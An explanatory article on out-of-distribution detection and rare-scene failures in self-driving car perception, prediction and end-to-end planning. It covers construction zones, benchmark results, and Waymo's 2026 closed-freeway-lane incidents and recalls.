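# Out-of-distribution detection for self-driving cars, and why conformal coverage does not guarantee safety on rare scenes

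## How a self-driving car sees and predicts, and what counts as out of distribution

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to drive itself, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Engineers train models, mostly deep neural networks, on large collections of recorded driving to recognise a cyclist or predict where a van will go next, rather than writing the rules by hand. The models apply patterns from the recordings to new scenes. This tends to work when the new scenes resemble the recordings, but a construction zone often looks different from them.

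Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and conformal prediction both try to deal with the problem. OOD detection looks for inputs that the process behind the training data would never or almost never produce, so that the car can slow down, stop or ask for help. Conformal prediction uses a model's output to build a region, such as a patch of road, that contains the true value with a stated probability. Judging either method requires knowing what the car's models do and what it means for training data to cover a scene.

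### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car is following a cyclist on an ordinary two-lane street. Thirty metres ahead, a delivery van is stopped at the kerb, and the cyclist will have to swing out to pass it.

Cameras capture detailed colour images but don't measure depth accurately. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, but rain, snow and fog degrade it. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner explain in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* that many cars therefore carry both. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded highway roadworks with six cameras, a 128-channel lidar scanning twenty times a second, and satellite positioning accurate to about a centimetre.

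Perception software turns these readings into a description of the street. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) distinguishes three basic functions. Classification gives an object a category. Object detection also finds where the object is. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category, which shows how far the road surface and the pavement extend. The detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, a position, a size, a heading and a confidence score. Here the list contains a cyclist and a van.

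Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next, so the system can work out the cyclist's speed and past path. Trajectory prediction uses this history, usually together with a map, to predict possible paths for each road user over the next few seconds. For example, the cyclist might swing left around the van or brake behind it. The map contains information the operator surveyed in advance, such as lane centrelines and speed limits. The planner uses all of this to choose the car's own path and speed, and a controller converts them into steering and braking.

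Errors at one stage carry over to the next. If the detector misses the van, the predictor won't forecast that the van will swing, and the planner may start to overtake just as it does.

Widely used open platforms such as Autoware and Apollo keep detection, tracking and prediction in separate submodules, according to the survey *To New Beginnings* (2025). Newer end-to-end designs merge them and learn every step from sensor data to a driving plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. Engineers tune a separate detector for detection scores that may have little to do with good driving, and information is lost when one module passes its results to the next. Many current end-to-end systems still have recognisable stages. UniAD, an influential example, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, which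 its designers organised around the quality of the final plan.

Cars that merge the stages still encounter unfamiliar scenes, and merging can even add a source of them. Guan and colleagues note that a system trained to imitate human drivers may drift slightly off the path a human would take, where the views of the road are rare in its training data. This leads to more errors, and the car drifts further.

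### The training distribution and its support

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) treats the training set as a finite number of independent samples from a joint distribution with density p_train(x, y). Here x is one input, such as a second of sensor data, and y is the correct answer, such as the true boxes or the path the cyclist took. This training distribution is an idealised description of how the data came about, including which cities the fleet visited, at what hours, with which sensors, and which clips the engineers kept. Its support is the set of inputs x for which p_train(x) > 0.

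A scene can lie in the support and still be so rare that the training set probably contains no example of it. On any working day, the recording fleet could have met a fire engine crossing a junction against a red light. If such a scene appears in one clip out of 100,000 and the training set has 20,000 clips, the chance that the training set contains no example is (1 − 0.00001)^20,000, or about 82%. Sinha and colleagues make the general point that a model may do badly on rare inputs even when the training and test distributions are identical, because a finite sample hardly covers them.

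New combinations of familiar parts are harder to classify as in or out of distribution. Suppose a fleet recorded roundabouts only in a warm city and snow only in a city without roundabouts. If a is the road layout and b is the weather, then for a snowy roundabout p_train(a) and p_train(b) are both positive, but p_train(a, b) is zero. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) calls such cases "out-of-combination" and separates them from scenes with an element that training never included. People usually manage new combinations because they know how to handle each part. *LongComp* (2025) tests whether trajectory predictors do too. It sorts traffic scenes by what the car itself is doing and by what the traffic around it is doing, withholds some pairings from training, and tests on those pairings.

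Some things could not have appeared in the recordings at all. A pavement delivery robot is outside the support of any dataset that predates such robots, so more driving in the old conditions would not have captured one. By contrast, collecting more of the same data eventually works for the fire engine.

In practice, the edge of the support is blurry. Sensor noise gives almost any image some tiny probability, which is why the definition of an OOD input has to include "almost never". In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no clear point in that sequence at which the photographs become OOD, so somebody has to choose where to draw the line, and the choice can be arbitrary.

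### Ways in which the distribution can shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training or calibration data and that of the data the car encounters in use. (Calibration data are labelled examples that engineers hold back from training, which conformal methods need.) The simplest kind of shift is a change in appearance. At night, the street has the same cyclist and van, and the correct boxes are the same, but the pixels differ. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes but p(y | x), the distribution of correct answers given the input, does not.

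Class frequencies can also change, which is called label shift. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians. The class frequencies p(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same, so pedestrians look much as they did in training. Label shift is hard to detect with an alarm that examines one frame at a time, because every frame may look normal.

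A new class of object is a more drastic change, often called semantic shift. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that standard lidar detectors work with a closed set of classes, so they can report only the kinds of object they were trained on. Such a detector can only give the delivery robot a wrong class or draw no box around it.

The correct reading of an input can also change while the input stays the same, which Sinha and colleagues classify as concept shift. For example, yellow lines in Germany mark temporary lanes and override the white ones, but in the United States they normally separate opposing traffic. A model that learned one convention will misread the other even when the image is clear.

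Driving researchers have their own terms for much of this. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts unusual cases into five levels by how hard they are to detect. From easiest to hardest, these are single pixels, changes of domain (weather, place, time of day), strange objects, strange scenes, and scenarios that only a sequence of images reveals. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) groups the lower four levels into two, covariate and semantic. The scenario level fits less neatly, for a reason discussed below.

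### A construction zone, part by part

Now the same street has roadworks. Cones run diagonally across the white line and close a lane. There is an orange sign, an excavator where the cyclist would have ridden, and a worker with a paddle who lets traffic through one direction at a time.

Detectors have been trained on many examples of the asphalt, cars and human figures in this scene, and mostly of the cones too. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024), which labels more than 5,000 work zones from 18 US cities, found that many earlier datasets included cones but none had labels for the other work-zone objects. It labels 15 categories, including drums, barriers, fences, arrow boards, work vehicles and police officers. Missing labels also do harm, because ordinary training treats an unlabelled drum in an image as background, and the detector learns to ignore it.

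The machines and signs are much less familiar. Work vehicles vary with the job, and barriers and police cars vary from city to city. Ghosh and colleagues counted 360 different texts and 62 different graphics on 8,242 temporary signs and message boards, and most of these texts and graphics were uncommon. Some signs concern only pedestrians or delivery drivers, and some make sense only together with another sign.

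The worker is only partly out of distribution. A detector trained on pedestrians will probably find the person, but pedestrians on an ordinary street don't direct traffic. In one sequence from the dataset, the worker holds up the STOP side of a paddle, a truck passes, and the worker turns the paddle to SLOW. The bounding boxes hardly change, but the car should now move forward slowly instead of waiting.

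The layout of a work zone is perhaps its least familiar feature to a model trained on ordinary roads. Painted lines show where to drive on nearly every other stretch of road, and the model learns this pattern well, but in a work zone the cones override the lines. *WorkDrive* (2026) attributes the difficulty to temporary devices, which redraw the drivable space and break the structure that routine driving relies on. Cones don't always indicate an active work zone, since a few cones in a car park don't close a road. Ghosh and colleagues labelled only about 80% of their images as active work zones.

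Finally, the map is out of date. Xie and colleagues drove the same highway corridor by day and by night, about a week apart, and the layout changed slightly between the two drives. For the simulated half of their dataset, they programmed the driving agent to follow the edges marked by cones instead of the map's centrelines. A predictor that uses the old map without that rule will tend to predict that the van will continue straight down a lane that no longer exists.

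So one zone can contain a rare scene, a new combination and an unknown object at once. The next section covers measurements of learned models' poor performance in such places.

### The operational design domain

A self-driving car is designed to work only within its operational design domain (ODD), a set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, adds that an ODD may also require particular traffic or road features to be present or absent. An ODD can exclude roadworks. The vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, on well-marked roads that are not under construction.

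Even if a car's ODD excludes roadworks, the car still has to notice when it reaches them. Guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to detect when its design conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by a manoeuvre that minimises risk. Xie and colleagues observe that standard ODDs assume stable lane markings, predictable signs and uniform traffic, and a work zone can violate all of these assumptions within a few hundred metres.

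Engineers write the ODD to describe the conditions they intend the car to handle, while the training distribution depends on where the recording cars happened to go. An ODD of "highways, day and night, including roadworks" is reasonable and includes a worker on foot after dark. But the night drives recorded by Xie and colleagues contain only 39 labelled pedestrian boxes, from two tracks and therefore at most two people. The team left pedestrians out of its night-time evaluation because there were too few to score. If a model trained on those drives encountered such a worker, it would be within its ODD but would have trained on almost no similar examples.

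Training data can also include images from outside the ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied software that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. They checked 12,212 training images against the ODD for the task and found that only 7,868, about 64%, were inside it. Checking whether an image is inside the ODD therefore does not establish whether it resembles the training data, and Dario and colleagues use a separate monitor for each.

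### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

People who discuss OOD detection often confuse whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the model is wrong about it, and whether the situation is dangerous. The answers to these three questions frequently differ.

Guérin and colleagues distinguish inputs that are unfamiliar to a model from inputs it gets wrong. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer. Even a perfect OOD detector would raise alarms on unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, making the car stop needlessly. It would also miss the model's mistakes on familiar inputs, such as failing to find an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street. They conclude that researchers should score a monitor by the errors it catches. That seems right, although not every error is a hazard. If the model labels a parked van a truck, the mistake probably changes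 nothing, since the planner has to steer around the vehicle either way.

Conversely, a scene can be unfamiliar but safe. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in a driving simulator, includes scenes with a cone in the neighbouring lane, which the training scenes did not have. The correct behaviour is to drive on as normal, and braking hard for the cone may create a danger.

A row of parked cars is a hard case for any detector of unfamiliar inputs, because nothing in the image is new and the model may identify every visible object correctly. A child could still run out from between two of the cars, so a careful driver slows down. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* puts such situations in a separate category because the hazard does not appear in the current data.

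## What unfamiliar scenes do to learned detectors and predictors

### Wrong classes and missing objects

A detector with a fixed list of classes can only mislabel or miss a new kind of object, such as a dog in the road. A wrong label is sometimes harmless. A planner will probably brake for a dog labelled as a pedestrian, although the predictor will forecast a person's walking motion for it.

It is usually worse if an object gets no box, and standard training makes this likely because it treats unlabelled objects as background. The network proposes many regions of each image that might contain an object. If a region matches a labelled box, training pushes the network's output for it towards that box's label. Otherwise, training pushes the output towards a background class, which also covers road surface, walls and sky. In a car with separate detection and planning modules, the planner works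 from the list of boxes, so it treats the patch of road under a missed tyre as empty.

In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested how often detectors find such objects. They gathered 1,500 real scenes from Germany, Singapore and China, with 5,937 objects that were in the car's path or about to enter it. More than 90% of the objects belonged to classes that the usual lists leave out, such as dogs, pushchairs and traffic cones. The researchers scored each detector by average recall, the share of objects it finds, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the box must fit. The best detector scored 12.8%, against 40.4% on ordinary scenes from the dataset it had trained on. Under the loosest requirement, it found 23.2% of the objects. Li and colleagues accepted a box whatever its label, so wrong labels can't explain the drop; the detectors mostly failed to put a usable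 box around the object.

These figures are from 2022, and they overstate how often the same detectors would fail in normal traffic. Li and colleagues selected 1,057 of the scenes using a search program that threw out every candidate another detector had already recognised as a common object, deliberately leaving objects that were hard to detect.

The car's sensors often picked up the missed objects. The search program removed the ground from the lidar cloud, grouped the remaining points into clusters, and used camera models only to discard background and common traffic. On the German scenes, which people had picked without its help, it found 44.9% of the large unusual objects, where a match required its box and the true box to overlap by at least half of their combined area. Faster R-CNN, a standard camera detector, found 8.3%. When the required overlap was 30%, the program found 63.9% and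 Faster R-CNN found 28.8%.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move far from the training data in almost any direction. A detector's confidence therefore can't be relied on to drop when it mislabels a strange input.

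These networks combine linear layers with the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, the network computes f(x) = Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and vector a. The input space is therefore divided into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The line can cross only finitely many boundaries, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.

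From then on, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for that class. The lead of the top class k over another class r is

α(v_k − v_r) · x + (a_k − a_r).

This lead grows in proportion to α, unless the two rows give the same value for x. The network converts scores into confidence with the softmax function, which divides e^(f_k) by the sum of e^(f_r) over all classes. With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, confidence rises from 62% at α = 1 to 99.3% at α = 10, even though the input is further from anything in the training data.

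Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the effect farther from the training data. Other designs avoid it. In a radial basis function network, the scores shrink with distance from the training examples, so the predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a ReLU network an extra class that dominates the other classes far from the data.

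Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and so an image can't move off to infinity. The theorem does show that nothing in the design of a ReLU network forces confidence down on unfamiliar inputs. Experiments, including the tests of OOD scores in later sections, have to measure how high confidence stays for an excavator or a drum.

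### Rare road users and work-zone objects

A detector can do badly on some members of a class it was trained to recognize. *PMMA* (2026) points out that public datasets sort road users into broad groups such as pedestrians and cyclists, and that few label people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes separately. If one labelled pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, a detector could miss every wheelchair user and lose only 0.2 percentage points of recall. Suitable test data has been scarce. According to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), one earlier collection of over 17,000 images covers only indoor places such as hospitals. *PMMA* adds more than 28,000 images in nine categories.

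Road workers seem to be an easier case than the equipment around them. Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector on their ROADWork dataset of 7,416 images, using two kinds of outlines. People drew one set by hand, and a general-purpose segmentation model produced the other from hand-drawn boxes. Compared with the model's outlines, the hand-drawn ones raised average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with missed objects and false detections, by only 1.2 points for workers but by 26.9 points for arrow boards. The segmentation model could trace people well, whatever they wore, but not arrow boards.

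Some general-purpose detectors can look for any type of object that engineers name in text. In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues tested two of these, Detic and OpenSeeD, on work-zone objects, and the better one scored 4.2. Mask R-CNN, an older conventional detector, scored 29.9 after training on ROADWork. Ghosh and colleagues think the text accompanying web images probably contains little about work zones. The trained detector was also far better at finding work zones in other datasets. In the driving dataset BDD100K, it found 411 images with 85% precision, while Detic found 32 with 52% precision.

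Models also performed poorly at reading signs and describing whole scenes. A text-reading model got only 13% of the words right on small signs, and about 35% when the trained detector first cropped the signs and the team enlarged them. LLaVA, a model that describes images, produced many false or useless sentences about work zones. Further training on a specialised dataset (fine-tuning) removed much of the useless text, but the model still described objects that weren't there. Giving it the detector's list of objects reduced these errors.

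### Predictors that continue old paths

Even if the detector finds the van and labels it correctly, the predictor still has to forecast where the van will go. In most recorded driving, the best clue is where it has just been. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *WOD-E2E* that on the popular nuScenes dataset, extending a car's past motion can give strong planning results without any camera images. A model trained on such data gains little from learning to use the shape of the road.

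Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested predictors on scenes where past motion is a poor guide. They started with scenes recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami, in which a predictor receives two seconds of a vehicle's movement and forecasts the next three. Then they bent the road ahead. Each point of the lane map has coordinates (s_x, s_y), where s_x is the distance ahead of the vehicle. They moved it to

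(s_x, s_y + f(s_x − 5)).

The function f is zero for negative values, so the first five metres stay the same. After that, f produces a single turn, a double turn or a series of ripples. For example, one of the single turns shifts the road sideways by 0.002d³ metres at d metres past the five-metre mark. The shift reaches 2 metres at d = 10, and the road then continues straight in its new direction.

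The bends also had to be drivable. A vehicle on a curve of radius R slides if it goes faster than √(μgR), where g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the friction coefficient, which Bahari and colleagues set to 0.7. For a radius of 20 metres, the limit is about 42 km/h. Where the recorded vehicle was going too fast for the new bend, they slowed its past motion. To check that the altered scenes were drivable, they ran a rule-based predictor that follows the centre of the lane, and it stayed on the road in almost every scene.

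On the original scenes, only 1% or 2% of the predictions from three learned predictors left the road at any point. On the altered scenes, 63% of WIMP's predictions did, as did 66% of LaneGCN's and 82% of DATF's. These are worst cases, because the search tried many alterations of each scene and kept the one that sent the most predicted points off the road. On the gentlest bends, LaneGCN's predictions left the road in 8% of scenes. Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads similar to the difficult ones, and found real places where the model failed.

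The models may rely on past motion because it is nearly always enough in the training data. Fine-tuning on altered scenes cut LaneGCN's failures from 66% to 46%, so the model could learn to rely more on the road layout. Its average error on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 metres.

All the predictors in this experiment had a correct map of the bent road. In a work zone the map is often out of date, so even the lane-following rule that did so well here could fail.

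### When cones contradict the painted lanes

Most work-zone tests measure how a drive turns out, so they don't show whether the model followed the paint, the map or the cones. Ghosh and colleagues got closer to the cause by training two versions of a path predictor on the same recorded drives through work zones. One used a segmentation model whose training data had no labels for work-zone objects, and the other used a model trained to outline cones, drums and barriers. With the second model, the share of predicted paths within half a degree of the true direction rose from 67.2% to 75.3%, so part of the error came from not recognising the objects that mark the new lane. Even with the second model, the predictor failed in heavily blocked zones, and it sometimes predicted a path towards the vehicle in front regardless of the rest of the scene.

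In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) ran two end-to-end driving models through 75 simulated work zones with lane changes, merges, detours and exits. LEAD, which uses cameras, lidar and radar, succeeded on 35% of the routes and collided on 36%. SimLingo, which uses only cameras, succeeded on 40% and collided on 45%. On a standard benchmark in the same simulator, the reported success rates are 82% for LEAD and 67% for SimLingo. Both models had trained on the virtual towns, so new streets can't explain the drop. Sahu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the models misreading the narrowed corridors, although the routes also include other traffic and pedestrians.

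The two models tended to fail in different ways. Over the full set of 100 routes, which adds jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians, SimLingo hit fixed objects on 6 of 34 routes on clear days and on 16 of 33 on stormy nights. LEAD more often got stuck, on 13 of 33 routes in foggy dusk. *WZPlanner* (2026) reports that SimLingo was the stronger model on simple lane changes and merges, which are part of everyday driving. But on routes that merged, detoured and returned, SimLingo had 47 collisions, while a planner combining cameras and lidar had 29.

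Real cars have trouble with closed lanes too, as the 2026 robotaxi incidents in the next section illustrate.

### Newer driving models on rare scenes

Many recent end-to-end systems start from a large model already trained on images and text, or on video, and learn to output a driving path. Developers hope the model's general knowledge will help in scenes the driving data hardly covers. Xu and colleagues at Waymo built the WOD-E2E dataset to test such systems. It has 4,021 short segments of real driving in 11 categories, including construction, debris, special vehicles and cyclists.

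Xu and colleagues estimated how rare these scenes are by applying their selection method to 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the original distance. That figure combines all the categories, so each one is rarer still. The filters also depend on labels from Waymo's own detection, tracking and prediction software, so they may have missed scenes in which that software detected nothing unusual.

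For each test scene, human raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model's path earns the rating of a path that it is close to at three and five seconds, and less if it strays. Poutine scored 7.986, the highest of the 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists SimWAM at 7.84 and FROST-Drive at 7.856 among leading published results.

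These scores overstate the models' performance. No path can score below 4, even one that turns right where every rated path turns left. If a model's good paths averaged 9 and its bad ones all scored 4, an average of 7.84 would mean that 23% of its paths were bad. At 40 km/h or more, a path can also end up to 7.2 metres ahead of or behind the rated one after five seconds and keep the full rating. In a work zone, that could be the difference between stopping at a barrier and hitting it. The scoring is open-loop, meaning the model's path never moves the car, so small errors can't build up.

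Tests specifically on work zones gave worse results. In *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran six vision-language and driving models on ROADWork scenes. By their criterion, the models failed in 70% (GPT-4o) to 82% (SimLingo) of scenarios. They compared each predicted path with the recorded one in pixels, so a sensible alternative route could count as a failure. Several of the models are now out of date.

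Simulation avoids the problem of alternative routes, because any route that works counts. *BLUE* (2026) reports a success rate of 55% for SimLingo and 59% for its own improved version on the unfamiliar scenes of Fail2Drive, the simulator benchmark from the previous section. A rule-based driver that received the true state of the simulated world succeeded on 95%. So nearly all the scenes were drivable, and the learned models failed either to extract what they needed from the images or to act on it.

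### From a stopped car to a collision

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tests how six recent models react to a sudden obstacle. It uses real recordings with a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car digitally inserted into the path the vehicle had driven. Each edited scene differs from its original only in the pixels of the object and its shadow, so the object must be the cause of any change in the planned path. The objects are familiar, and a standard detector found them in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, but their position is rare.

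Two of the models, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, write a short explanation before they plan a path, so researchers can trace an error from one step to the next. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that training has biased the models towards expecting a car ahead to be moving. The sensible response to a moving car is to keep a distance from it, and this was Alpamayo 1.5's most common instruction. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, and the inserted car is stationary 20 metres ahead. If the vehicle keeps its speed, as it could behind a car moving equally fast, it reaches the stationary car in two seconds. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, would stop it in 6.25 metres, but a plan that merely follows the car ahead doesn't brake that hard, so the vehicle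 hits the stationary car.

With pedestrians, both Alpamayo models usually mentioned the person and wrote that the vehicle should slow down or stop, but most of the planned paths didn't slow down enough. Better detection alone wouldn't fix this, because the models had already identified the hazard. At least 62% of plans were unsafe for every combination of model and object. Theodoridis and colleagues also swapped the explanations between edited and original scenes. When the object was visible, an explanation that mentioned it made the path somewhat safer. However, both models still collided in most samples even with an explicit instruction to stop immediately.

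The other four models hardly reacted. When a crossing pedestrian appeared, AutoVLA's path changed by less than 5 centimetres on average in 34.9% of cases. SimWAM does well on Waymo's rare scenes, but its rate of unsafe outcomes was at most 2.3 percentage points lower than if it had ignored the object. The version of SimWAM in this test was trained on a different dataset, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a good average on rare scenes evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will make an emergency stop.

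Ordinary training may make the problem worse. Theodoridis and colleagues compared successive training stages of the model ReCogDrive at speeds below 20 km/h. As its score on normal driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, its safety gain from seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 percentage points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The part of the model that produces the path also changed between the first two stages, which may explain some of the first drop.

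### The case for larger models and simulated scenes

Some researchers expect these failures to shrink as models grow and developers create the rare scenes that recordings lack. The best evidence comes from the same benchmark. Theodoridis and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier version of ReCogDrive on edited scenes in which the correct path brakes before the obstacle. They mixed in ordinary scenes and scenes with the same objects beside the vehicle's path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for every inserted object. The training took only 276 update steps and changed just the part of the model that produces the path. The safety gain from seeing the obstacle rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while the score on normal driving fell from 86.2 to 86.0.

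The effect carried over to new cases. The fine-tuning had included no animals, but the model still gained 28.1 points in scenes with an animal in the road. In real, unedited images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. Theodoridis and colleagues argue that rare scenes are endlessly varied but call for far fewer behaviours, such as emergency braking. A model that already recognises a blocked road may need examples of the behaviour more than of every possible obstacle.

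Rewarding good driving probably wouldn't have been enough without such examples. The team had the model produce 32 candidate paths for each of 300 edited scenes, as in reinforcement learning. Only 1.3% of these groups of paths would have reinforced a safe path, because the model almost never braked hard.

Other work supports this. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns single-camera videos of rare events into training data for driving models, and reports that training on this data makes the models more robust in a simulator where their actions move the car. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) annotated 416,119 frames from Waymo's dataset with the objects that matter for each driving decision. Training on these annotated frames improved path prediction across eight models.

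The evidence that model size alone helps is weaker. On Waymo's test in 2025, AutoVLA, which builds on a large vision-language model, scored 7.556, and the lightweight Swin-Trajectory scored 7.543. Poutine builds on the same family of language models as AutoVLA but scored 0.43 points higher. Xu and colleagues attribute gaps like this mainly to differences in training data, written reasoning and reward. A newer model isn't always better either. When a standing pedestrian was two seconds ahead, Alpamayo 2 gained less than half as much safety as Alpamayo 1.5.

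Even after fine-tuning, nearly 46% of the plans for real images of a blocked lane were unsafe, and the benchmark covers only one kind of emergency. New places also contain new objects. Ghosh and colleagues improved detection across all their cities by 7.4 points as they added labelled images from more cities. When they adapted a detector from one city to the others without new labels, large gaps remained, including one of 20.7 points for vertical panels at the loosest fit.

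A car also has to do more than brake in a work zone. If it stops for every cone, it is safe for a moment but then blocks the lane, much as LEAD did in the fog. To get through, it has to recognise which side of the cones is open and notice when a worker turns the paddle from STOP to SLOW.

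## Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Companies must report safety defects they find in their vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, so Waymo's own account of many of these events is public. No cars had to go back to a garage for the recalls that followed, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and can update its software or restrict where it drives.

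### Thirteen entries in the spring

On April 11, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on April 19. Crews had planned these zones in advance, but the cars didn't recognise the signs, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A company committee began reviewing the events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

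On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, who said it "started freaking out" near a merge. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on June 8 its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation driving system, all able to drive on freeways without a human driver.

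According to Waymo, the system failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. For Phoenix, Waymo's filing mentions only the failure to recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, Waymo gives both causes but doesn't name the other hazards or say how many of the seven cars each cause affected.

The second cause is a planning error. Suppose a lorry brakes hard as two lanes merge, and the lane beyond the cones is empty. A planner that weighs a likely collision with the lorry against crossing a line of cones may steer into the closed lane, even if the detector has labelled every cone correctly. Better perception of construction zones, which most of the experiments in the previous section measured, wouldn't prevent this. Nor would an alarm for unfamiliar scenes, unless it changed how the planner ranked its options.

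The remedy addressed both causes. New software recognized construction zones better and gave them more priority relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better, reduce the risk of entering them, and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

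Advance notice of planned zones is probably the most dependable of these measures, because an operator can route cars around a closure that they would fail to recognise. It doesn't help when a crew starts early or closes a lane after a crash. Slowing down when the system detects a possible closure can help in those cases, and is the closest measure in the filing to an alarm with a fallback. But the system may not detect a closure if it has already classified the closed lane as open.

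Waymo began installing the software on June 16 and started to resume freeway driving on June 25. By June 29, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update.

### Eleven more in the autumn

The cars entered closed lanes again about three months later. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, citing the new recall documents.

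The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, has described two of the November events. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. (The three cars of November 5 and the three incidents of November 9 could be the same event with a wrong date in one account. If both dates are right, the Burlingame cars are among the first eight incidents.)

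On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. The restriction applies to both of the company's permits, for deployment and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people and machines were working. Groveman also told KQED that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed May 18 (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*), so the DMV was responding to a failure that had recurred after a fix as well as to the danger of each entry.

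Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued rides on ordinary streets and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. The DMV has set no timetable. A later section covers what could count as proof.

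On November 19, Waymo filed a second recall for closed freeway lanes, numbered 26E086. Press reports differ on its size. Rivers and Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, both give 4,488 vehicles, while The Machine Record, in *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, mentions a report of 3,871. The higher number is more likely to be right. The lower one matches the count in the June recall, so a reporter may have copied it from there, and Rivers says the new recall includes cars with the sixth-generation driving system, which the June recall left out. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim one.

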